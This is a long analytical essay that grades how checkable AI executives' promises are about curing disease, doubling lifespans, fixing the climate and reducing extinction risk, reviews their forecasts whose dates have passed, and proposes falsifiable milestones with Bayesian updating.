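| Haas, reported November 2026 | Cancer beaten in our generation's lifetime | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scores cover only these statements, and the speakers may have been more precise elsewhere. Many of the half points are debatable, so a gap of half a point means little. A high score doesn't mean a promise is likely to come true. Diamandis comes second because escape velocity has a built-in threshold, although few of the other speakers promise anything so extreme.

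### A high score and a low one

Amodei's cancer claims in *Machines of Loving Grace* earn full points for outcome and threshold because health agencies already count cancer cases and deaths, and he says how far both might fall. The threshold also lets readers check progress along the way. Cancer deaths would have to fall by about 26% every year to drop 95% in ten years, compared with about 2% a year now.

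His date gets half a point because the five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives. His conditions also get half a point, because he defines powerful AI in some detail but describes what could happen "if everything goes right", which nobody can check. His probability gets no points because he writes only that such reductions "seem possible".

The mechanism earns a full point. Besides the tenfold increase in major discoveries, Amodei mentions drugs that stop cancers early and treatments fitted to each tumor's genome. If powerful AI had existed for three years and biologists were still making about one major discovery a year, that would count against his reasoning long before the deadline for cancer.

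Haas gets one point out of six. Half of it is for the goal of beating cancer, which could mean curing every patient or turning the disease into something people live with. The other half is for the date, and that is generous because today's youngest adults could live until about 2100. He gives no threshold, probability, condition or mechanism. His statement would not be disproved if cancer killed as many people in 2090 as it does now. He could also claim to be right if researchers beat cancer with vaccines and used AI only to schedule appointments.

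None of the eight speakers gave a numerical probability. Only Amodei, in his November statement, said flatly that a fairly clear outcome will arrive by a fixed date. That makes it the easiest of the ten statements to prove wrong, even though his 2024 essay scores higher. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, directly contradicted the November statement, calling it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years.

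### How Amodei's wording changed

Amodei has repeated his medical forecast often enough for the changes in its wording to matter.

| Version | Promise | What it rules out | Latest date it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, October 2024 | Most cancer eliminated, Alzheimer's prevented and most mental illness cured within 5–10 years of powerful AI | Powerful AI existing for ten years while these diseases remain common | October 2036 if powerful AI arrives by October 2026; otherwise open |
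| Essay, September 2026 | AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" | Strictly, nothing; if "could" means "will", most major diseases still lacking a cure | September 2036 |
| Share-offering video, November 2026 | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "relics of the past" in less than a decade | Any of the four still being common | November 2036 |

In his 2024 essay, Amodei set aside the question of when powerful AI would arrive to concentrate on its effects, so his predictions have no fixed deadline. If it arrived in 2026, which he called an aggressive timeline, everything on his medical list would happen "7-12 years from now", which means by October 2036.

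His later statements about when AI will arrive give later deadlines. In January 2026 he wrote that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years, according to Fortune (2026). If it took the full two years, the medical forecast's ten-year deadline would be January 2038. The next month he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within ten years. If that took the full ten years, the medical forecast could not be proved wrong until 2046.

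It is also unclear who would decide that AI had met Amodei's definition and that the countdown to the deadline had begun. The definition includes proving unsolved mathematical theorems. 张 reports in *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman：AI已能生成新知识，智能体采用曲线“垂直上升”* that an OpenAI model has since solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down. But the definition also includes writing extremely good novels. People could argue for years about whether a model meets it, which would push back the deadline.

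In September 2026, Amodei replaced this uncertain start with "the next 5–10 years". The deadline hardly moved, since the aggressive timeline of 2024 also ended in autumn 2036. This is consistent with him thinking that powerful AI is arriving about when he hoped. But he kept "could", and he did not say which diseases are major. In the same essay he asked the industry to slow down, perhaps for a year or two, without saying whether this would delay the cures by the same amount.

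The November video dropped "could" and predicted a more ambitious outcome. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compares it with the 2024 essay disease by disease. In the essay, Amodei expected some rare cancers to persist and existing damage from Alzheimer's to be hard to reverse, and he predicted only better treatment for heart disease. In the video, all four conditions become relics. Large numbers of elderly patients still living with Alzheimer's in December 2036 would contradict the video, though the essay allows for some such patients.

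"Relics of the past" also uses an image instead of a percentage. In 2024 Amodei hoped that disease would one day sound to people "the way scurvy, smallpox, or bubonic plague sounds to us". Nobody gets smallpox any more, but a few people still get scurvy and plague. If a relic must be completely gone, like smallpox, one cancer patient would refute the forecast. But if the 95% cut in deaths is enough, Amodei could say he was right while cancer still killed almost 500,000 people a year, more than cervical cancer kills today.

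Other versions from the same month are much weaker. According to Constantin, Anthropic's founders wrote to investors that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" diseases including cancer and Alzheimer's. *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) reports that on November 19, the day the shares began trading, Amodei recalled a treatment that came too late for his father and said AI could help scientists develop the next one sooner. Nobody knows when that next treatment would come without AI, so its arrival date could not prove him wrong.

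### Doubling the human lifespan

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei guessed that AI could bring a century of biological progress in five or ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right". He thought that much progress might well double the human lifespan, so "we may be able to get that in five to ten years". He added that this was "not a very exact science".

Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Hilariously Claims AI Will Double Human Lifespans Within a Decade* quotes all these qualifications but leaves them out of the headline, so someone who saw only the headline would think the claim could be proved wrong in January 2035. The forum's own summary (World Economic Forum, 2025) keeps "could" but broadens the claim from biology to science in general and omits lifespans.

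Taken literally, "may be able to" is consistent with any outcome. If we treat the remark as a forecast, the deadline depends on when the ten years start. Ten years from the speech is January 2035. But Amodei also spoke of being two or three years from "the enabling technologies", and starting from their arrival would move the deadline to as late as January 2038.

In a footnote to his 2024 essay, Amodei warned that even if people doubled the human lifespan within the five to ten years, they might not yet be able to tell. Suppose that in 2035 doctors start giving 40-year-olds a drug that makes them age at half the normal speed. By 2038 the patients would be 43, with bodies aged about 41½, and the difference in their death rates would be very hard to detect. Researchers might need decades to confirm the effect from deaths alone. Until then, skeptics could not disprove a claim that the doubling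 had already happened.

He could have avoided some of this confusion by saying what he meant by lifespan. In the essay he doubles a life expectancy of about 75 to get 150. Gizmodo's writer got about 160 and pointed out that nobody has ever lived that long. Raising the average to 150 would require many people to live past that age, whereas one person reaching 150 would set a record.

### Words that prevent failure

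A few recurring expressions do most of the work of protecting these promises.

Almost no result would disprove a claim that AI "could" do something. A claim that AI will "help" sounds firmer but often commits the speaker to less. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Amodei said that AI "will help us cure cancer" and "may help us to eradicate tropical diseases". Software already helps doctors find tumors in mammograms, so someone could defend the word "help" today, whether or not a cure ever comes.

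TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) quotes Amodei's remarks about an "age of miracles", which include the condition "if we do this right". Nobody has defined what doing it right means, so if cancer were still common in 2036, one leader could blame slow regulators, another could blame companies that moved too fast, and both could still believe the forecast. A condition such as "if regulators approve very effective drugs within a year" would let outsiders check whether the excuse was true.

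A threshold can also be too low to mean much. Altman's hope for a candidate treatment is easier to check than most of the promises in the table, and he said that testing and regulatory review would take more time. But the month before Altman expressed this hope, Insilico had put rentosertib, an AI-designed drug for a deadly lung disease, into a Phase 3 trial. If that disease counts as major, AI had already fulfilled his hope. He may have meant a candidate found by a general model, or by OpenAI, but he would need to specify that.

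Brockman's forecast has a clear deadline but is vague about what will happen. On stage in November 2026, he said people would see "real delivery and real significant strides" in biology, health and curing diseases over the next 12 to 18 months, which means by May 2028 at the latest. This is still more specific than his earlier statement that curing disease was coming increasingly within reach.

But two very different results would fit Brockman's claim. In one, an AI-designed drug halves deaths in a cancer trial. In the other, AI finds more enzymes and speeds up laboratory work, but no patient lives longer. Biologists could honestly call the second result significant strides, since AI produced such results in 2026. The closest Brockman came to a threshold was "real delivery". If he meant that patients would receive new treatments, the second result would count as a failure, but he didn't say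 that.

When a speaker leaves out the threshold, listeners may supply one. The Polish technology site Telepolis.pl reported in *Już za momencik będziemy nieśmiertelni, czyli prezes OpenAI odleciał* that Brockman expects AI to find a cure for all diseases in about 18 months, though he made no such promise. A speaker who uses vague wording thus gets the publicity of a bold forecast but can still defend a modest one, whether or not they intended this.

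### When a vision needs a probability

Leaders could object that their claims are aims and shouldn't be graded as predictions. A city that aims for zero road deaths is giving its planners a goal to work towards, not predicting that nobody will die on its roads, so one fatal crash wouldn't refute the aim.

Amodei's 2024 essay supports this defence. He wrote it to offer "a genuinely inspiring vision of the future", and thought a concrete vision would advance discussion more than "a highly hedged and abstract one". He called his medical list unrigorous, expected its details to be wrong and invited experts to write something better. He also admitted he did not know whether the world he described was realistic. But he called his main medical claim "my basic prediction" and said he meant his predictions "earnestly and sincerely", so it is fair to grade them as forecasts.

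The defence holds when a speaker wants to show people a goal worth pursuing, because such a goal has to be desirable and possible but needn't be likely. It also holds for a genuinely conditional prediction. If someone says that powerful AI would cure most cancer within ten years, and powerful AI never arrives, the prediction has not failed.

Leaving the claim as a vision is harder to defend when somebody uses it to justify a risk. Delaying a cancer cure by a year would break even if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 800, but that earlier figure assumed that the cure was certain. If AI had a 50% chance of producing the cure, the figure would be one in 1,600, and at 5% it would be one in 16,000. Someone who offers only a vision gives none of these numbers, so nobody can tell how much risk the vision justifies.

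On the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Tristan Harris said that curing cancer is one of the most common arguments he hears from people racing to build superintelligence. Even Amodei, who wants to slow down, relies on AI-driven cures for disease being reasonably likely when he counts lost benefits as a drawback of not building AI.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, Amodei also wrote in August 2026 that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He added that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché that most people find deceptive, and that what would work is "actually curing cancer". An actual cure is a higher standard than any scoring rule, but governments have to decide how fast to let AI develop before they know whether it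 will come.

Leaders can express uncertainty with a range, such as a 10% to 40% chance of curing cancer by 2036, which is far more informative than "could". This addresses a more serious objection, that nobody knows the probability and so "could" may be more honest than a precise figure. Amodei was willing to give a 90% probability of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and he could also give probabilities for what those geniuses would cure.

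## Predictions whose dates have passed

Amodei's deadline for curing major diseases is still a decade away, but AI leaders have made other forecasts that people can check now. Most of these concern the capabilities of AI systems. Forecasts of AI's benefits to people rarely include a date, and the dates given are usually in the 2030s.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
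|---|---|---|---|
| **What AI could do** | | | |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | April 2026 | Missed |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI, perhaps as early as 2026 | No deadline | Could not fail |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Late, and only shown for Anthropic |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that have novel insights | End of 2026 | Came true |
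| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| **What good it would bring** | | | |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI-designed drugs in clinical trials | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | The same company's first clinical trials | End of 2026 | Open, but none by mid-November |

These are well-known forecasts by leaders of frontier developers, each with a date before 2027. They are not a random sample, because people remember impressive successes and embarrassing failures, and anyone choosing cases after seeing the results can easily favor one or the other. Musk has made many predictions, and a different choice among them could change the score. Both forecasts about benefits concern a single company, because Hassabis gave dates for it while most other leaders made promises too vague to have failed yet. He therefore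 looks worse in the table than leaders who were less specific.

### What AI would be able to do

In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". The blogger thezvi called this a bold prediction in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, but added that its boldness depended on how one read it. On a generous reading the forecast was already true, since Google DeepMind had announced a month earlier that its AlphaEvolve system had improved on the best known solutions to several mathematical problems.

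Results in 2026 went far beyond that. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Computer scientists had assumed that in the worst case the work grows exponentially, so that adding some fixed number of choices always doubles it. The refutation is a method whose work grows more slowly. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the method with no human input.

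In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, so the refutation is a clearer example of a system having an insight by itself. Either result fulfils Altman's forecast on any reasonable reading.

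OpenAI's goal of building an AI research intern is harder to judge. In a livestream in October 2025, Altman set targets of September 2026 for an "automated AI research intern" and March 2028 for a "true automated AI researcher", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, described the 2026 goal as an "intern-level research assistant". Neither description specifies what an intern must be able to do. About six months before the deadline, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a test when he said people should be able to hand the system tasks "that would take a person a few days", according to Hvylya's account of his interview with MIT Technology Review.

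OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on September 6 that the company had reached the goal. It defined an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition matches the task length in Pachocki's test, but Hvylya had told readers to expect a system that could handle small research problems by itself. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The claim is plausible, since human interns need help too, but OpenAI set the target, chose the definition and did the measuring.

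Amodei said powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but gave no latest date. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO thinks AGI in 2026 is possible* notes that he also warned it could take "much longer", so his prediction could only have been wrong if powerful AI had arrived before 2026. In January 2026 he thought it might be one to two years away but again said it could be considerably further off. OpenAI's figures suggest that current systems still fall short of his definition, because they need a lot of supervision on long tasks.

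The two less successful forecasts had clearer deadlines. In March 2025, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) puts AI's share of the programming of Anthropic's own products at 90%. It appeared more than four months after the deadline, though Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier. The figure also leaves out most of the world's programmers, who do not work at AI companies. In April 2024, Musk told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. Three months before that period ended, Amodei still thought comparable AI was at least a year away.

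### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind spun out in 2021 to design drugs with AlphaFold and its successors. At Davos in January 2025, he said he hoped to have "some AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year", and added, "That's the plan" (Bloomberg, *DeepMind's Hassabis Sees AI-Designed Drug Trials This Year*, 2025). In July, Colin Murdoch, then Isomorphic's president, told Fortune (2025) that the company was getting ready to test its drugs in people and that clinical trials were "the next big milestone".

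In January 2025, Hassabis expected Isomorphic Labs' first clinical trials by the end of that year, but none had begun when the year ended. At Davos again in January 2026, he said he expected the first trials by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026).

In May 2026 Hassabis told Bloomberg that he had "misspoken" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, which are tests in cells and animals. Quartz (2026) reports that Isomorphic had by then begun such tests. Someone speaking on a panel could easily drop the "pre-", and Murdoch gave no date for human trials. But the explanation came 16 months after the remark, which news agencies had reported as a promise of human trials. Accepting it would remove the missed forecast from the record and leave no benefit forecast whose date has passed.

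The newer date also looks doubtful. Later in May, Hassabis declined to give Fortune (2026) a timeline. On November 2, Max Jaderberg, now Isomorphic's president, said that its drug work was still preclinical and that the company was in its "first innings" (Dina, *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, 2026). He also said that the company's hypothesis "has been proven". Preclinical results can show that a molecule attaches to its target and that animals tolerate it, but not that it helps patients. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding on November 17, about six weeks before the newer date, it described its programs as moving "towards clinical trials" and did not say when they would start. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) confirms that none of its drugs had entered a clinical trial.

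Even if Isomorphic had started giving a new drug to volunteers in a clinical trial in 2025, as it originally predicted, no patient would have had a proven treatment yet.

### The first approved AI drug

No AI-discovered drug had full approval from the FDA, the US drug regulator, in October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). None of the leaders in the table gave a date for the first approval, so the lack of one does not contradict a forecast. But none of the cures they promise has yet been fully approved by the regulator that most drug companies care about most.

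The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis that Nimbus Therapeutics discovered and the Japanese company Takeda is developing. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on a placebo. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% for Sotyktu, an existing drug that works on the same protein. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the FDA's decision.

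Approval of zasocitinib might not settle whether AI has produced its first drug. Nimbus used physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Graham Heap, who leads the program at Takeda, told Dermatology Times that AI lets researchers design and screen far more compounds. But Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said he would not use the term "first AI-approved drug" for a compound the company identified in 2020. Drug designers also already knew about the target. Zasocitinib would therefore be good evidence that computing can improve a drug, but not that AI can find treatments for diseases nobody understands.

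Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). AI also chose the target of rentosertib, whose large trial will not finish until 2029.

### Watson's decade in cancer care

An older case shows that a capability does not always lead to a benefit, even given time. IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Two years later, IBM and the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that the hospital would use Watson in its mission to end cancer, starting with leukemia. Watson would suggest treatments to doctors based on patients' records and the medical literature.

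The University of Texas System audited the project in 2016 and found that it had cost $62 million. The hospital had not used it with patients, and the prototype did not work with the hospital's new record system. STAT, a medical news outlet, reported in 2018 that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations by a related product, Watson for Oncology. Engineers and doctors had trained that product largely on hypothetical patients. IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business in 2022.

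Watson was far weaker than today's models, so its failure is weak evidence of what they can do. It is more useful as an example of how a public success can mislead. Quiz questions have short answers that a host can check immediately, but doctors may wait years to learn whether they chose the right cancer treatment, and even then they do not know how the patient would have fared on another treatment.

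### Why capability forecasts did better

Two of the five capability forecasts have come true, but neither of the two benefit forecasts has. These proportions mean little because there are so few cases and OpenAI itself judged one of the successes. The difference in the size of the achievements is more informative. AI settled a mathematical question that had been open since 1859, while the most advanced drug that could arguably be called an AI drug is an improved treatment for psoriasis.

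Part of the difference comes from who controls the result. OpenAI could build a research intern with its own staff and computers, but a drug company also needs animal tests, manufacturers, hospitals, volunteers and a regulator's permission. Drugs also take longer to check. The Lean community took a day to certify the Riemann proof, while each patient in rentosertib's trial needs a year of treatment.

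Drug development is also slow. About seven years will have passed between the discovery of zasocitinib and the FDA's decision. At that pace, a drug that AI found today would reach an FDA decision around 2033, about five years after the period covered by Brockman's forecast of significant strides ends. The models of 2026 have not had time to produce an approved drug, so the lack of one is weak evidence against them.

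Isomorphic has not started a trial, so slow trials cannot explain its missed date. The delay must have come earlier, from designing the molecules, testing them in animals or preparing them for human trials, or the plan was too optimistic. AI research has bottlenecks too. OpenAI expects that as agents take over more of its researchers' work, the tasks hardest to automate will hold up progress. It warns that progress will probably not keep pace with the amount of code written or the number of experiments run.

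These explanations predict different things about the next several years:

| Main cause of the gap | What people would then see |
|---|---|
| Too little time so far | Approvals of AI-discovered drugs climb from about 2030, as today's trials finish |
| Too little capacity for trials | Promising candidates pile up waiting for patients and hospitals, and approvals stay flat |
| Slow adoption | Regulators approve the drugs, but few patients get them and death rates hardly move |
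| AI that predicts the human body poorly | AI-discovered drugs fail in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs |
| Overoptimistic leaders | Companies keep missing dates for steps that come before any trial |

More than one of them could be true. Phase 2 trial results should be among the earliest useful evidence, because they show whether a drug helps patients and do not depend on how many people eventually receive it.

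Amodei's original medical forecast required powerful AI to arrive and then medicine to advance ten times faster. Suppose the results of 2026 persuade someone to raise the chance of powerful AI arriving soon from 50% to 90%. If they still see only a 10% chance that it would cure most diseases within ten years, their estimate of the chance that both happen rises from 5% to 9%. An AI proof of another famous theorem could add at most one more percentage point, because it would only make powerful AI seem more likely to arrive. Good results in patients could add far more, because they could raise the 10% chance of cures.

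## Turning the claims into checkable milestones

People could start checking well before 2036 whether the promise to cure most diseases is on track, if they agreed now on what to measure. People seldom agree on such measures in advance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says that public debates about AI are full of bold claims but rarely lead to "precise, falsifiable forecasts". It introduces a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The Forecasting Research Institute asks them for such forecasts every month.

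### From a promise to a forecast

The scoring rule described earlier shows what a promise lacks. Seven steps can supply it:

1. Choose an outcome and the source that will report it. "Disease" could mean deaths, new cases or years of illness.
2. Set a threshold and a date.
3. Write down the trend without advanced AI, so that AI gets no credit for progress that was already under way.
4. Add early indicators, which would have to move years before the final outcome does.
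5. Decide how much AI must contribute for a result to count.
6. Ask the speaker how likely the final outcome is, and how likely each early indicator would be if the final claim were right.
7. Name a judge who gains nothing from the answer.

A milestone's wording has to settle small disputes in advance. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, ran a question for the drug company Roche about new filings for clinical trials. Its rules count a filing made with a partner company but not a second filing for the same drug. In another question, about how many of Insilico's drugs will enter Phase 3, the site counts rentosertib once even though the company lists it twice.

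It matters who judges whether a milestone has been met, because a company may judge itself, as OpenAI did when it decided that it had built an AI research intern. The Forecasting Research Institute uses its own panel as judge for some questions, such as whether AGI exists. This takes the decision away from the companies, but forecasters then have to predict other people's opinions as well as AI's progress. The institute revised its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers found an error in how it had presented a question of this kind. Milestones based on death rates need much less interpretation.

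### Curing most diseases by 2036

Amodei's September 2026 claim has a deadline, autumn 2036, but testing it requires a list of major diseases. A reasonable list would be the 20 diseases that cause the greatest loss of healthy life in rich countries, according to the Global Burden of Disease study. The study adds up years lost to early death and years spent ill, weighted by severity, so it gives proper weight to depression and back pain, which a count of deaths would not. Restricting the list to rich countries makes the test fairer, since Amodei says that eradicating infectious diseases everywhere also depends on poverty and inequality. Fixing the list now would prevent anyone from later replacing Alzheimer's with an easier disease.

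"Cured" could mean that a disease's age-adjusted burden has fallen by 90%. Without the adjustment, an aging population could hide real progress. If the number of people over 80 doubled while each one's risk of dying fell by a third, deaths in that group would still rise by a third. "Most" would mean at least 11 of the 20 diseases. A 90% fall in a decade requires a decline of about 21% a year, roughly ten times the current pace for cancer deaths, so ordinary progress would be hard to mistake for success.

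Early indicators have to come from clinical trials. Suppose 60% of AI-discovered drugs pass Phase 2, about twice BIO's figure for all drugs. If their Phase 1 success rate so far holds and they do as well as other drugs after Phase 2, about 27% of those entering human trials would reach the market. If one approved drug in ten counts as a cure, which is generous, each disease would need about 30 candidates for a 55% chance of a cure, or about 600 candidates for all 20 diseases.

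| By the end of | Marker | Starting point | On track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI-discovered drugs for the 20 diseases that have entered human trials | 117 for all diseases | 600 |
| 2031 | Share of these drugs that pass Phase 2, from at least 100 results | About 40%, from a small sample | 60% |
| 2031 | Listed diseases with an approved AI-discovered drug that removed 90% of the burden in a trial | None | 3 |
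| 2036 | Listed diseases whose age-adjusted burden has fallen by 90% | None | 11 |

Even this schedule is tight. Doctors would need perhaps three years to treat enough patients, so regulators would have to approve most of the drugs by the end of 2033. That would leave five years, instead of the usual seven, to test drugs that entered trials at the end of 2028. A speaker who expects much shorter trials, as Amodei does for very effective drugs, could set the first marker later but should say so before 2028.

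Milestones also need an agreed baseline. ProMarket, an online publication on economics, treats 40% as the industry's ordinary success rate in Phase 2, so it sees no advantage for AI-designed molecules there. Against BIO's figure of 29%, the same result looks like a large improvement.

### Which drugs count as AI's

IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) reports the figure of 117 from an analysis presented at a 2026 cancer conference. Only eight of those drugs had completed Phase 2. Two other publications estimated that more than 173 AI-designed programs were in clinical development in early 2026. According to IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug makers, an older analysis found 67 AI-discovered molecules among 6,147 drugs in development, but only 24 drugs whose targets AI had discovered. The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug,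 so each count depends on the counter's own judgment of which drugs qualify.

Forecasting sites have had to write their own rules for what counts as an AI-generated drug. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the question *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* counts a drug only if AI helped design the molecule, not if AI only chose the target. But Leiden thinks drug development most needs help with choosing the right target, so this rule could exclude AI's most valuable contribution. A better rule would count either contribution if the company had recorded it in a public register before the first human trial.

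A register works for single drugs but not for the burden of a whole disease, which also depends on existing treatments, diet and money. We could instead credit AI with any improvement beyond the earlier trend, but other events can change that trend. Think Global Health's *Around the World, Chronic Diseases Are Rising* reports falls of 43% for HIV/AIDS and 42% for tuberculosis, and quotes a researcher who fears that cuts in foreign aid threaten this progress. If tuberculosis deaths rose because clinics had closed, comparing them with the trend would hide any good that AI had done. If donors later reopened the clinics, AI would get credit for their work. For infectious diseases, the judge should therefore compare places that use the new treatments with places that have similar health spending but don't use them yet.

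### How far a missed marker should lower belief

Suppose a listener gives the cure claim a 50% chance of being right, and by the end of 2028 only 300 of the 600 drugs have entered trials. The listener needs two more numbers: how likely this miss was if the claim is right, say 20%, and how likely it was if the claim is wrong, say 80%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, then gives

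P(right, given a miss) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

By the same reasoning, reaching 600 would have raised the listener's belief to 80%. In the earlier calculation about delay, lowering the probability of a cancer cure from 50% to 20% would make a year's delay worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 4,000, instead of one in 1,600.

After a miss, a speaker will be tempted to say that the marker never mattered much. If a miss had a 60% chance even when the claim was right, the listener's belief in the claim would fall only to 43%. The 60% may be an honest estimate, but the speaker should give it in advance, because reaching such a marker would also provide little support for the claim.

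Good early markers are hard to find. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to draw simple networks of questions leading to an AI catastrophe. A later series on the forecasting site Metaculus, also called *Conditional Trees* (2024), paired the question of whether AI will reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 with the four most informative nearer-term questions. People can forecast the final outcome separately for each possible answer to a nearer-term question, and comparing those forecasts shows how much they think the answer matters.

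Answers to milestone questions often matter less than people hope. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a related project that brought together people worried about AI and people skeptical of those worries. The typical pair disagreed by 22.7 percentage points about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. One of the best questions with an answer by 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Clinical trials should be more informative about cures, since a drug has to pass through them to reach patients. But several missed milestones can share one cause, so the second usually adds less information than the first. If few drugs enter trials, for instance, few can win approval.

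Forecasts change as deadlines approach. Traders in Manifold's market *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* at one point put the chance at 30%. Later, after a few more people had traded, it was 9%. Only a few dozen people had traded, so these figures are more useful as an example of how forecasts change than as a measure of expert opinion.

### Fixing the climate

Altman's promise of "fixing the climate" needs a threshold as well as a date. Warming roughly stops when people no longer add carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, so net-zero emissions by 2050 is a reasonable threshold. If emissions fell in a straight line from 2026 to that target, they would be about 42% lower in 2036. If Altman rejects this reading, he should offer another.

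| By the end of | Marker | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | A company sells a battery or solar panel containing a material that AI discovered | Millions of predicted crystals, most of which nobody has made |
| 2031 | Clean steel, cement or fertilizer costs no more than the ordinary product without subsidies, thanks to a process that AI helped develop | The clean versions usually cost more |
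| 2036 | Energy-related carbon dioxide emissions are at least 40% below their 2026 level | The IEA's 2026 projection |

The judge should keep using the IEA's 2026 projection even after the agency publishes new ones. Later editions will include whatever AI has already achieved, which would hide AI's contribution. But beating an IEA projection doesn't prove that AI was responsible. For years, solar power spread faster than the agency projected, without help from frontier models.

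To assign credit, the judge would add up the emissions avoided through the technologies named in the first two markers and through measured uses of AI, such as finding methane leaks. The judge would then subtract emissions from data centers and from any economic growth that AI caused. If emissions fell by 40% because governments taxed carbon, the world would reach the threshold, but the claim that AI would fix the climate would still fail.

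Hassabis's suggestion that energy should cost "basically zero" would have to be checked against a different outcome, such as the price of new solar power with batteries. The baseline is especially important here because the cost of electricity from large solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. If that rate continued, the cost would fall by more than 80% in the next ten years, so even a predicted fall of 80% could happen without advanced AI.

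### Lowering extinction risk

Nobody can measure extinction risk by counting extinctions. A catastrophe might leave no survivors to record it, and a decade without one is weak evidence that AI has helped, because humanity would probably survive the decade without AI too. On Ord's figures, humanity has about a 99.1% chance of surviving ten years of all the dangers other than AI. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that AI has removed those dangers completely. After ten years without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule raises that to only 50.2%.

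Forecasts can replace measurements, but they vary widely. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Superforecasters are people who have predicted short-term events accurately, but no one's accuracy at predicting extinction has been tested. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) compared ways of estimating existential risk and found no single best one, though they recommend structured surveys of experts.

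One such survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), bears on whether AI would make people safer from other dangers. It covers catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and of any catastrophe at 15%, which leaves about 5% for other causes. If progress is slow, the estimate for an AI-related catastrophe is 2%, and experts attribute roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which also leaves about 5% for other causes.

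So the experts seem to expect rapid AI progress to add a new danger without reducing the others. This inference is rough, because medians don't subtract exactly and some experts may count an AI-designed pandemic as AI-related. But someone who believes AI will end a period of high risk should expect the second 5% to shrink, and could ask the same experts again every few years to see whether it does.

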